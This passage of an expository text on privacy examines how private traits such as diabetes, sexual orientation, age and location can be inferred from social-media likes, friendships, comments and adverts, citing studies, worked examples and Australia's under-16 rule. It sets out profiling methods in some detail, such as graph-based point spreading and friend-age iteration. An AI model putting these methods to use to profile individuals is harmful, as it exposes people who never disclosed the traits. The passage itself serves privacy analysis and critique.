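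If the observer had given one sailor a 10% chance of infection, the release could raise the estimate to about 94%, because the odds can now change by a factor of up to e<sup>100 × 0.05</sup>, or about 148, instead of 1.05. Removing the sailor's own record would barely help, because the other 99 would reveal the same thing.

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala made this general objection in 2011. Bailie and colleagues, who cite their work, show that if all n records in a dataset depend completely on one another, the limit on how much an observer's estimate can grow may rise from e<sup>ε</sup> to e<sup>nε</sup>. Real records rarely depend on one another completely, but those of friends, relatives and colleagues usually do to some degree.

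Ghosh and Kleinberg (2017), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, study the cases between these extremes. They define *inferential privacy* by the largest factor by which an observer might revise the probability that a person's record has a given value. The factor depends on the observer's prior beliefs, so they calculate it for a specified set of them. Differential privacy limits this factor to e<sup>ε</sup> if people's records are independent. The factor can be much larger if the records are correlated, though it stays fairly small when the correlations are weak or each person resembles only a few others.

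One of their results applies directly to social media because it covers yes-or-no traits that are positively correlated, as homophily and social contagion tend to make them. For such traits, they found an exact formula for the worst case, borrowed from the physics of magnets. A weak external field can align a whole magnet if neighbouring atoms pull each other the same way, and a little evidence about a group can likewise settle an observer's beliefs about all its members. As ε rises, the amount those beliefs could change grows slowly at first, but in some networks it then jumps at a critical value. A publisher who relaxes the protection slightly could therefore expose people far more than expected. The worst case occurs with one of the most common protection methods, adding noise to a total.

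These theorems show that such a jump could happen, but not how close any real social network is to one. Ghosh and Kleinberg also do not treat every inference as a violation, and say that protecting people from inferences may be desirable in some cases but not all.

### Comparing attacks with imputation

A similar question arises when someone publishes a trained model instead of a table. In an *attribute inference attack* on a model, the attacker knows part of a person's record and uses the model to infer the rest. Researchers have reported several successful attacks. But since the 1970s, survey statisticians have filled in missing answers by *imputation*, predicting them from the person's other answers and patterns in other people's records. If an attack does no better than imputation, the attacker has gained no extra information from the model.

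*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) made this comparison on census records (Census19) and hospital records (Texas-100X). In the attacks it tested, the attacker tries each possible value of the missing trait and observes how the model responds. The strongest version also weights each value by its probability under imputation.

| Dataset and trait | Always guess the most common value | Imputation without the model | Strongest attack that queries the model |
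|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, gender | 52% | 59% | 64% |
| Census19, race | 78% | 82% | 83% |
| Texas-100X, gender | 62% | 66% | 68% |
| Texas-100X, ethnicity | 72% | 72% | 74% |

The strongest attack was right only one to five percentage points more often than imputation. Three other attacks mostly did worse than always guessing the most common value. One of the earlier attacks was right about race in Census19 only 6% of the time. Jayaraman and Evans also found that the risk was the same for people inside and outside the training data.

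The results so far support Bun and colleagues, since the attacks mostly exploited general patterns. But imputation had an advantage, because it started with plenty of data from the same population. Jayaraman and Evans therefore varied how many records the attacker had. They used each method to pick the 100 patients in Texas-100X most likely to be Hispanic, and measured its precision. They also added a "white-box" attack, which searches the model's internals for the artificial neurons most closely associated with the trait.

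| Records the attacker already had | Imputation | Attack that only queries the model | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from the model, but for an attacker with only 50, looking inside the model roughly doubled the precision. Neither training the model with differential privacy nor removing the most vulnerable records eliminated the risk.

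Jayaraman and Evans conclude that such an inference is harmless "science" only if the attacker already knows the pattern. I think this is the best reply to the smoking example, which people find innocent partly because they already know that smoking causes cancer. A company that trains a model on millions of private histories may hold patterns that nobody else knows, and it can pass them on by sharing the model.

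### People who never took part

Suppose 50,000 volunteers let researchers compare their posts with their medical records. The researchers train a model on these data with differential privacy, and an advertiser runs it on saltmarsh_wren's posts. Researchers have used volunteers' data similarly before, most famously to predict traits from Facebook Likes.

Differential privacy does not protect her from this inference. She has no record in the training data, so the guarantee holds fully for her even if the model correctly infers that she has diabetes. The volunteers consented to the use of their own records but could not consent for her. No single volunteer could have protected her by dropping out either, because differential privacy ensures that the model would have been almost the same without that volunteer.

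Dalenius would count the prediction as a disclosure about her, while Bun and colleagues would presumably compare it to the prediction about Mr S, though they could agree on every fact of the case. The researchers found a pattern with their volunteers' consent, whereas the advertiser applied it to someone who had agreed to nothing. The smoking example is a defense of the researchers, but one can object to the advertiser without calling science a privacy attack. Whether she has any legal rights over the prediction is a separate matter.

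### Which inferences people accept

People's reactions do not follow either definition closely. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a large language model (LLM), a program that can read text and answer questions about it, might infer from their past conversations. Each participant chose six inferences that stood out. The researchers' software then added the ones it rated most sensitive, for 215 in total.

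Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and were mostly curious rather than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort with inferences they found intrusive was much lower when the inference was also surprising (1.7, compared with 3.2 when it was not).

In 15 cases, participants were uncomfortable with a correct inference, including one about legal records related to a participant's gender identity. In another 22 cases, the inference that made them uncomfortable was wrong. A definition of disclosure that covers only correct guesses would therefore leave out more than half of these 37 cases.

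Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.8 for the AI platform, 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside tools that might act on the user's behalf. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with the others. They were least willing to share inferences about relationships and most willing to share those about their interests.

The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI, and the inferences came from private conversations rather than social media. Monteiro and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The participants had also seen the inferences and the messages they were based on, whereas saltmarsh_wren may never learn that the advertiser made a prediction about her.

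## Predicting traits from likes, groups and friends

The advertiser's prediction about saltmarsh_wren would come from *supervised learning*, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. Social media sites have many such examples, because some people state traits that others leave out. The program represents each person's activity as a vector, a list of numbers with one place for each possible action. On a site with only three pages, about ferries, ward nursing and low-sugar recipes, someone who follows only the first two has the vector (1, 1, 0).

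A classifier then learns from the people who state a trait how much each action counts for or against it, and applies those weights to everyone else. In logistic regression, a common and simple classifier, the formula is

log(odds) = a + b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + b<sub>m</sub>x<sub>m</sub>,

where the odds are the chance of having the trait divided by the chance of not having it, x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the person took action i and 0 if not, and b<sub>i</sub> is the weight of that action.

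Researchers usually measure accuracy by withholding the answers of some people who stated the trait and having the classifier predict those answers. The published figures therefore mostly describe people who were willing to state the trait. A man who hides his sexual orientation may also avoid pages that hint at it, so a classifier could be less accurate for him than for the men in the test.

### How weak cues add up

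In the survey example, a review of a glucose monitor raised the observer's estimate that a woman has diabetes from 10% to 40%. This is the result if 30% of people with diabetes have reviewed a monitor and only 5% of other people have. Among 1,000 people, 30 of the 100 with diabetes and 45 of the 900 without it have reviewed a monitor, so 30 of the 75 reviewers, or 40%, have diabetes. Bayes' rule gives the same answer using odds. A review is six times as common among people with diabetes, so it multiplies the odds of diabetes by six, from 1:9 to 6:9, which is 40%.

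The woman might also follow the page of low-sugar recipes, as do 60% of people with diabetes and 20% of everyone else. Following it is three times as common among people with diabetes, so the odds that she has it would triple to 18 to 9, a probability of 67%. Three more cues, each only twice as common among people with diabetes, would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, though none of the five cues would be convincing alone.

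This multiplication is only correct if the cues are independent among people with the trait and also among people without it. Real cues often overlap. Someone who looks after a diabetic father may well both review a monitor and follow the recipe page. If 24 of the 30 reviewers with diabetes and 30 of the 45 without it follow the page, then 24 of the 54 people with both cues have diabetes, which is 44%. The second cue adds four percentage points, but an observer who multiplied the odds would estimate 67%.

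The naive Bayes classifier that Cormode and colleagues used counts overlapping cues as separate evidence, because it assumes that cues are independent given the trait. Logistic regression fits all its weights together, so a cue that mostly repeats another gets a smaller weight if the training data include enough people with each combination of cues.

### Facebook Likes

The best-known demonstration is by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They studied 58,466 American volunteers who had used the Facebook application myPersonality and shared their profiles, Likes and test results. At the time, anyone could see a user's Likes by default.

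Kosinski and colleagues built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. Almost every entry was zero, since the average volunteer had 170 Likes. They condensed the table with singular-value decomposition, a method that finds which Likes tend to occur together and replaces the thousands of columns with far fewer summary scores, usually 100 per person. They then predicted traits from these scores, using logistic regression for traits with two values and linear regression for numerical ones. In each of ten rounds, they trained the models on nine tenths of the volunteers and predicted the traits of the remaining tenth.

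| Distinction | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian American | 0.95 |
| Male or female | 0.93 |
| Gay or heterosexual, among men | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 |
| Gay or heterosexual, among women | 0.75 |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 0.65–0.73 |
| Whether the user's parents stayed together until the user was 21 | 0.60 |

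Very little of this evidence came from pages that name the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users the researchers labelled gay were connected with explicitly gay groups. The model relied on popular pages, such as "Britney Spears", that are each weak evidence. Some associations have no obvious explanation. For example, liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. A user who avoided every page that names the trait would have removed only a small part of the evidence. Even a single random Like gave some predictive power, and each further Like added less than the one before.

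Personality was harder to predict. The best result was for openness to experience, where predicted and measured scores correlated at 0.43, not far below the 0.50 correlation between the same people's scores when they took the test twice. Later studies found similar correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues that found correlations from 0.29 to 0.40 for the five main personality traits. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43. A correlation of that size accounts for about 18% of the variation in income, which may be useful to an advertiser but allows only a very rough guess about any one person.

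As with the diabetes program, most of the people flagged can lack the trait even when the AUC is high. Kosinski and colleagues write that their model "correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases", but each "case" is a pair of men, one from each group. In the sample, 4.3% of the men were labelled gay, or 430 in every 10,000. They do not report precision, but we can estimate it by assuming that the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups. With an AUC of 0.88, a cut-off that flags half of the gay men (215) would also flag about 460 heterosexual men, so only about 32% of the flagged men would be gay.

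That is still more than seven times the base rate, so the model does much better than chance. But it would mislabel about two in three of the men it flags, and Kosinski and colleagues warn that such predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life even when they are wrong.

### Single comments on Reddit

Simple classifiers can also predict traits from text, though less well than some recent claims suggest. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) used more than a million Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender, age, country or personality type on the site. An embedding model turned each comment into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for comments with similar meanings. Logistic regression and decision trees then predicted each commenter's traits from these vectors.

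A forum's topic was a poor guide to which traits its comments revealed. Forums about feminism gave weak predictions of gender, and a forum about one personality type gave weak predictions of personality. A forum about basic income gave the strongest predictions on average. Agarwalla and Sayer suggest that people who discuss money describe their own circumstances, sometimes outright, as in "I'm a single male". Some of the classifiers' success may therefore come from traits that users had stated rather than from inference.

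Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into a score for each group, then averages the groups' scores. The "lift", or improvement in macro-F1 over always guessing the larger group, averaged 0.25 for gender, 0.24 for being under 25, and between 0.20 and 0.23 for four personality traits.

These lifts make the results look better than they are, because they are measured against always guessing one group, an unusually weak baseline for this score. If the groups are equal in size, that baseline scores 0.33, while flipping a coin scores 0.50. A lift of 0.25 then means a score of about 0.58, only slightly better than the coin. The best single result, a lift of 0.44 for predicting whether users of a bipolar disorder forum were under 25, would mean a score of about 0.78.

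Agarwalla and Sayer also tested only pairs of forums and traits that had looked promising in earlier runs. They don't say how they separated training comments from test comments, so the same author may have appeared in both. A classifier could then have scored well by recognising individual authors' habits without learning anything general about gender or age. The study is decent evidence that one comment often contains a faint cue. An account's full history contains many such cues, and large language models can process it as a whole.

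### Friends and groups

An observer can also infer a person's traits from what other people have revealed. In 2009, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles of fellow students and alumni for a class project called Gaydar. Marcus (2009) reported in *‘Too much information’* that they had found that the share of a man's friends who identified as gay helped to predict whether he was gay. The method relies on homophily, the tendency of people to befriend others like themselves.

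Elena Zheleva and Lise Getoor generalised the idea the same year in *To Join or Not to Join*. Their LINK classifier represents each user as a vector with an entry for every other person on the site, set to 1 if that person is a friend. It uses friendships as Kosinski and colleagues used Likes. Their GROUP classifier does the same with the groups a user has joined.

LINK can find patterns that a count of similar friends would miss. Suppose a diabetes nurse who does not have the condition has befriended many of her patients. A method that counts friends with diabetes would treat friendship with her as slight evidence against having it. LINK can learn from the patients who state their diagnosis that friendship with her is strong evidence for it. But it needs enough of her friends to have stated the trait, and most people on a site have few friends in common with any given user.

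### Combining friends and behaviour

Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, combined friendships and behaviour in a single graph. It contained 1.1 million users of Google+, a former social network, along with 48,706 apps, books, films and other items they had reviewed, and 210 majors, employers and cities from their profiles. Each user was linked to their friends, the items they had reviewed and the attributes they had stated.

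Their method gives the target user a fixed number of points and spreads them across the graph. In each round, every user passes points to friends, to people who reviewed the same items, and to people who share a stated attribute. A tenth of all points then returns to the target, which keeps most of them among people who are close to the target in the graph. If s is the list of everyone's points, M describes how each user divides them, and e puts all the points on the target, a round is

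s<sub>new</sub> = αe + (1 − α)M<sup>T</sup>s<sub>old</sub>, with α = 0.1.

This is equivalent to a random walk that keeps jumping back to where it started. Without the jumps, the points would eventually settle into the same pattern for every target, and the method would predict the same city for everyone.

Suppose Mia has 60 points and two friends, Ann and Ben, and has reviewed a ferry app that Cas and Dee also reviewed. Leaving aside the returning tenth, half of her points go to her friends, 15 each. The other half go to the app's three reviewers, 10 each, including 10 back to Mia. Ann and Cas say they live in Port, Dee says she lives in Cliffe, and Ben doesn't state a city. When the users pass their points on to their stated cities, Port gets 25 and Cliffe gets 10, so the method would predict that Mia lives in Port. In later rounds, Ben's points reach his own friends, so even a friend who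 doesn't state a city helps the observer.

Gong and Liu's gains over other methods imply the following shares of users for whom the top guess was right, averaged across majors, employers and cities.

| Evidence | Top guess right |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common value) | about 7% |
| Reviews only | about 21% |
| Friends only | about 36% |
| Friends and reviews together | about 43% |

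For cities alone, the combined method was right for 57% of users, and for over 90% of the half with the highest-confidence predictions. An attacker who doesn't care which people they profile can therefore be much more accurate by guessing only for that half. Joining the friend and review vectors end to end and running logistic regression did worse than using friends alone.

The test was artificial in several ways. Gong and Liu picked five test users for each major, employer and city, so small cities counted as much as large ones. All the test users had reviewed at least five items, although two thirds of the site's users had reviewed none. Everyone tested for a city had lived in one of the 70 on the list, but only 8% of all users had stated one of those cities. If applied to the whole site, the method would also guess a listed city for people who had never lived in any of them. However, Gong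 and Liu weighted every line in the graph equally, and an attacker could probably do better by learning which friendships and reviews matter most.

### People without an account

If a person's friends are enough to predict their traits, a site may be able to profile people who have never joined it, creating what critics call a *shadow profile*. Members often let a site's phone app read their contact lists, which also contain non-members. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, used such contacts to predict which non-members know each other. A report on their work, *What online social networks may know about non-members* (2012), gives about a 40% chance of correctly predicting such an acquaintance under certain conditions.

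Researchers can rarely check predictions about people who left no data, so they usually use historical data instead. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, used 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, a defunct social network that numbered its users in the order they joined. They treated later members as non-users and asked what the site could have predicted about their sexual orientation from the members who had already joined.

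Their classifier correctly classified 52% of non-users who had at least one friend on the site. However, 47% of the users with a stated romantic interest were heterosexual men, so labelling everyone a heterosexual man would probably have been nearly as accurate. The results for smaller groups are more informative. When about a tenth of a gay man's friends on the site were gay men, the classifier identified him 9% of the time, compared with a base rate of about 4%. This figure rose clearly when the share of gay friends was between 20% and 50%.

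In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) returned to a defunct network and added relationship status to the traits being predicted. He found that predictions about non-users improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and that the two effects multiplied. So a new member who uploads a contact list harms outsiders' privacy more on a large site than on a small one.

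Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, repeated the exercise on a live site. For each person, they looked only at friends who had joined Twitter earlier and used its phone app, and guessed the most common city among them. The guess was right for 32% of people, with a median error of 69 kilometres. Guesses based on random users had a median error of 6,309 kilometres, but this baseline is easy to beat because those users could live anywhere in the world. Predictions about the content of people's biographies were no better than chance overall, and beat chance only for people with more contacts than average.

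All of these "non-users" eventually joined, and people who never join may have different kinds of friends. Garcia and colleagues also identified each user's friends from the people the user mentioned after joining. Twitter could not have seen those mentions beforehand and would have had to rely on contact lists, which also include people who are not friends. Garcia and colleagues stress that they showed companies could build such profiles, but found no evidence that companies do.

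### How much friends' posts predict

In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) claim that a person's social ties alone provide 95% of the potential accuracy in predicting that person. If so, leaving a site would do almost nothing to prevent such predictions.

Researchers collected about 31 million posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each of them mentioned most. For each user, they estimated how uncertain the next word is, given earlier posts. The typical uncertainty was about 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among roughly 100 equally likely words, although users had vocabularies of about 5,000. By Fano's inequality, this uncertainty limits how often any program could guess the next word correctly. The limit was about 53% using only a user's own past posts, and about the same using the past posts of eight or nine contacts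 instead.

Bagrow and colleagues then extrapolated beyond 15 contacts. They estimated that the ceiling would level off at 60.8% with friends' posts alone and at 64.0% with the user's own posts added. The 95% figure is 60.8% divided by 64.0%.

But much of that 95% doesn't depend on friendship. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the friends' posts with posts by strangers, the ceiling still reached 51.2%, because everyone uses common phrases and many people discuss the same news. By the same division, strangers' posts provide 80% of the achievable accuracy. Real friends add about ten percentage points to the ceiling, which is much less alarming than the 95% figure.

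The study also measured how well words could be predicted, not traits, and correctly guessing a word such as "the" reveals nothing about a person's health. Bagrow and colleagues argue that a program able to predict someone's words could be used to build a profile, for example by comparing how likely the person is to praise each political party, but they did not build such a profile. They also acknowledge that friends' posts would change after a user left, so the evidence would go out of date. There is more direct support in a 2017 study. According to Garcia and colleagues, Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky inferred Twitter users' attributes using only text that the users' contacts had written.

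### What one person's silence protects

If saltmarsh_wren had never reviewed a glucose monitor, she would be among the 925 of the 1,000 people in the example who have not reviewed one. Of those 925, 70 have diabetes, so the observer would estimate her chance of having it at about 8% instead of 40%.

It would not stop her relatives from posting. Suppose her sister posts about diabetes in the family, and such posts are three times as common among relatives of people with the condition as among relatives of people without it. If the cues are independent, the estimate rises from 8% to about 20%. She could ask her sister to delete the posts, but she may not know that they exist or that anyone would connect them to her.

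Her silence would not weaken the classifier either. Sarigol and colleagues also predicted the orientation of Friendster *members* who had kept it private, and varied the share of other members who stated theirs. Once that share reached about 30%, it made little difference which members had stated their orientation. One person's refusal to state it changes nothing, and a large majority would have to refuse before the predictions became much less accurate.

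Garcia disagrees with the remedy Kosinski and colleagues hoped for, which was to give each user transparency and control over their own information. In his lecture *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, he calls for collective solutions instead, because other people's decisions affect what a site can infer about someone who shares nothing.

Not disclosing a trait still protects some people well. When Sarigol and colleagues' classifier labelled a Friendster member a gay woman, it was right up to 60% of the time, but it found only 2 to 4% of the gay women in the test. A better classifier might find more. Friends reveal least about traits that they neither share nor mention, and about people who have few friends on the site.

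## Estimating age

Saltmarsh_wren's joke about an abolished school exam sets a minimum on her age, because anyone who sat that exam must have been at school before the country scrapped it. Most clues to age are less definite. People make many of their friends at school, so friends' ages and graduation years are evidence about a user's own. Vocabulary, interests and hours of use also vary with age, and a classifier can learn how much weight to give each from users who state a birth date. It might learn, for example, that accounts that mention homework and don't post on weekday mornings usually belong to teenagers.

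### Friends and school years

Until late 2009, anyone who joined Facebook's New York City network could by default see the full profiles of its other members. Dey, Tang and colleagues, in *Estimating Age Privacy Leakage in Online Social Networks*, collected 1.67 million of these profiles in July 2009. By March 2010, Facebook had changed its default settings, and only 1.5% of the 1.47 million remaining accounts showed an age to strangers. The researchers excluded inactive accounts and tried to estimate the other 1.19 million users' birth years from what strangers could still see. They checked their estimates against the birth years that 419,395 of those users had shown in 2009.

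About 17% of the users hid their friend lists. But a friendship appears on both friends' lists, so hiding one leaves the other visible. Dey and colleagues searched the visible lists for users who had hidden their own, and recovered at least 15 friends for 46% of them.

They used the strongest evidence available for each user and turned to weaker evidence only for the users who were left.

| Evidence | Users | Average error |
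|---|---|---|
| Stated birth year | 15,975 | none, if true |
| Stated year of leaving high school | 215,846 | 1.1 years |
| Six or more friends from the same school class | 453,596 | 1.9 years |
| Estimated ages of friends, and of their friends | about 505,000 | 4.5 years |

A graduation year is almost as good as a birth year, since most people finish high school between 17 and 19. From 255,012 people who showed both, Dey and colleagues fitted the formula

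birth year = 0.9368 × graduation year + 108.2107,

which puts the birth of somebody in the class of 2005 around the middle of 1986. If a user showed no graduation year but had at least six friends from one class at one school, they assumed that the user belonged to that class too.

For everyone else, they updated an estimate in rounds:

x<sub>new</sub> = αx<sub>old</sub> + (1 − α)F.

Here x is the user's estimated age, F is the 70th percentile of their friends' estimated ages, and α is how much of the old estimate is kept each round. α was 0.6 for users with up to 20 friends with estimated ages, and 0.9 for users with more.

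Suppose Nora has ten such friends, the current estimate of her age is 36, and F is 41. The new estimate is 0.6 × 36 + 0.4 × 41 = 38. In the same round, another friend of hers gets a first estimate from his own friends. His estimate counts towards Nora's F in the next round, so hers comes to depend on people she may never have met. Dey and colleagues stopped after five rounds, when no more users were gaining estimates.

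Across all the users Dey and colleagues could check, the average error was 2.7 years, and 84% of the estimates were within four years. Giving everyone the average birth year would have produced an error of 8.5 years. For users who hid their age, graduation year and friend list, the error was 2.8 years, but that figure leaves out the 45% of such users for whom the search found ten friends or fewer. Hiding a friend list may therefore have protected many of them. The researchers wanted Facebook to also remove such users from their friends' visible lists, which users cannot do themselves.

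### Why older users are harder to place

The average error was less than a tenth of a user's age for users up to 50, but more than a quarter for those over 70, which is more than 18 years for a 72-year-old.

Older users gave fewer hints about their age. More than 70% of users under 25 showed a birth or graduation year, compared with fewer than 40% of those over 50. Older users also had less than half as many friends as 30-year-olds, and their friends varied more in age. The average age of a user's friends rose steadily with the user's own age up to about 50. It stopped rising after 60, so users in their seventies looked much like users in their sixties. The estimates also tended to be too young because the site had far more young users than old ones. Dey and colleagues estimated that 79% of New York's users were 40 or younger, so the method would probably do worse on a site with older users.

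Language gives a weaker signal, at least in short texts. Agarwalla and Sayer's classifiers were probably only slightly better than chance at telling from a single Reddit comment whether the writer was under 25. A test with one cut-off also cannot reveal the problem with older users, because it puts 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds in the same group.

### Adverts as evidence

An observer can also estimate age from the adverts a site shows someone. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, used 435,314 adverts that 891 Australian Facebook users had seen between 2021 and 2023. These volunteers had installed a browser plug-in that recorded the adverts and had answered a questionnaire about themselves. An LLM wrote a short description of each advert, then used the descriptions to guess which of seven age brackets each person belonged to, without being trained on other volunteers'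 answers.

For 100 browsing sessions, six people made the same guesses after looking at the adverts.

| Who guessed | Evidence | Right bracket | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 14% | 2.29 brackets |
| Six people | One session | 22% | 1.58 brackets |
| Most accurate LLM | One session | 30% | 1.15 brackets |
| A cheaper LLM | A person's whole advert history | 41% | 0.85 brackets |

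These errors are measured in age brackets, so they are not comparable with the 2.7 years on Facebook. The 100 sessions also seem to have been easier than most, since the cheaper model was off by 1.33 brackets on them but by 1.64 on all 63,864 sessions, which is hardly better than a slightly informed guess. The result for whole histories is more worrying, because it covers all 891 people and the error is less than half of what Chen and colleagues got by guessing from census figures. Some of that accuracy may come from information people gave Facebook themselves, because Facebook asks for a birth date and lets advertisers target age groups.

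### Age prediction in use

Companies now infer the ages of their own users, mainly to find children who gave a false birth date. OpenAI has published a list of the signals it uses for its chatbot, ChatGPT. *Our approach to age prediction* lists the age of the account, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user discusses. If the system predicts that a user is under 18, it moves the account to a teen version with limits on content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay, even if the user gave an adult's birth date.

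The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that ChatGPT's age-detection system had mistaken minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million under-age users a week, that would be about 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode. The 12% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the system mistakes adults for minors, because a company can nearly always miss fewer children by flagging more adults.

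In a hypothetical example, a site has 1,000,000 accounts, of which children below the age limit hold 50,000 (5%). The site's classifier scores each account, and the site flags every account above a threshold. At the lower of two thresholds, the site catches 90% of the under-age accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Under-age accounts flagged | 45,000 (90%) | 30,000 (60%) |
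| Under-age accounts missed | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Other accounts wrongly flagged | 47,500 (5%) | 9,500 (1%) |
| Precision | 49% | 76% |

At the lower threshold, more than half of the flags are wrong, even though the classifier correctly identifies at least 90% of each group. With a higher threshold, 38,000 fewer people are wrongly flagged, but 15,000 more children are missed.

The mistakes would probably cluster around the age limit. A method that is typically off by two or three years can tell a 9-year-old from a 40-year-old, but it will often confuse a 15-year-old with a 17-year-old.

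### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, has focused on ten: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The law does not require age inference or any other single method. According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), platforms cannot rely only on the age people declare, and should combine checks in layers. A platform might first infer which accounts seem to belong to children, then ask those users for a selfie and use software to estimate their age from it. If the platform still has reason to doubt the result, it should ask for stronger evidence, such as a check against a bank record or identity document. When it announced this guidance, eSafety (2025) recommended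 the least invasive techniques available and said that platforms would not have to verify every Australian's age.

By March 2026, eSafety had found that some platforms had invested in age inference, while others had models but chose not to use them to estimate age. Some relied on very few signals, and some models took months to flag an account with high confidence. eSafety did not name the platforms, because it was still investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

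The later layers had weaknesses too. Facial estimation makes more errors near age 16, where accuracy matters most. Some platforms also let users try it ten times or more, although good practice is to allow no more than five attempts. If a 15-year-old had a 20% chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be 67% in five attempts and 89% in ten. Attempts with the same face are not independent, but a change in lighting or angle may be enough to change the result.

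Platforms told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. That is a count of accounts, and many children had several. Surveys give a better idea of the effect:

- In eSafety's survey of 898 parents in early 2026, the share whose child had an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. About seven in ten children who had been on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok still had their accounts there.
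- A later eSafety report found a smaller fall, from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids*. It also found that 81.5% of children still used a restricted platform, which some can do without an account.
- A study published in June 2026 found that 85% of a group of young Australians still used restricted platforms. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) gives their ages as 12 to 17, which would include some who may legally have accounts, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, gives them as 12 to 15.

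Among parents whose child had kept an account, 67% said one reason was that the platform had not yet asked for proof of age. So the main problem seems to have been platforms failing to check ages, rather than children getting past the checks. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a July test that supports this. Testers who had helped design the age-check regime opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, and nine of the ten platforms never asked them for proof. By October, the government was preparing to sue the companies behind the five platforms under investigation.

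### Appeals that ask for a name

An adult wrongly flagged as a minor needs some way to object, but doing so can turn an attribute check into identity disclosure. ChatGPT users who want to leave teen mode verify their age through Persona, an outside company, which may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. Users who don't want to provide them can stay in teen mode. If a social media platform mistakes an Australian for a child, that person has more to lose, because the platform is supposed to close the account.

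Suppose saltmarsh_wren's site wrongly flags her as too young, perhaps because her night shifts mean she is online at the same hours as teenagers, and she sends her driving licence to a similar company. That company now has her real name and knows that she uses the site. Even if it deletes the licence on time, it passes her date of birth to the site, and that date is a quasi-identifier. If the 60 women in her anonymity set were born at random over five years, there is about a 97% chance that none of the others shares her exact birth date. The site could then find her in any list of local residents that includes birth dates. The site needs to know only whether she is over 16, so the company could send a yes or no instead of the date.

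At the lower threshold in the example, 47,500 people would face this choice because of an error. If a fifth of them gave up their accounts rather than show a document, the site would lose 9,500 legitimate users. Those with the strongest reasons to hide their names would probably leave first.

### Safety and privacy

One argument for inferring age is that children lie about it, so a limit that relies on their word mostly restricts the honest ones. The Australian government wants to give children more time to develop digital skills and resilience before they face the risks of having an account. Inference also spares most adults a more intrusive check. In the example, 92,500 people would have to prove their age, compared with all one million if the site checked everyone. Teenagers can get some benefit too, since OpenAI shows no adverts to accounts in its teen version.

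The privacy objection is that a site can spare most people an age check only by profiling everyone, including the children it means to protect. A list of accounts that probably belong to children is dangerous if it reaches people who would harm them, and Dey and colleagues name criminals looking for girls among those who might want to estimate ages. Dey, Ding and Ross argue in *The High-School Profiling Attack* that online privacy laws can increase the risk to minors. For instance, a child who poses as an adult to get past a ban loses the protections that a site gives to registered minors, such as a sparse public profile. Reddit raised both privacy and political expression when it challenged the Australian law in the High Court in November 2026, and a rights group argued that the law takes away young people's freedom of political communication. The government called the law a modest measure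 to reduce harm (The Express Tribune, *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*, 2026).

Neither side has much evidence about harm yet. eSafety saw no notable change in complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-16s in January and February 2026, compared with a year earlier. Teachers' representatives told it they had not seen the feared harm to vulnerable children who lost their accounts over the summer. But most of the children on the largest platforms still had their accounts, so these early observations cannot show what a well-enforced limit would do.

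## Estimating location

Saltmarsh_wren's complaint about a late ferry narrows down where she lives, but only to towns with a ferry. How much that reveals depends on what the observer wants to know, and the same is true of a program's guess that is wrong by 5 km.

| What the observer wants to know | Effect of a 5 km error |
|---|---|
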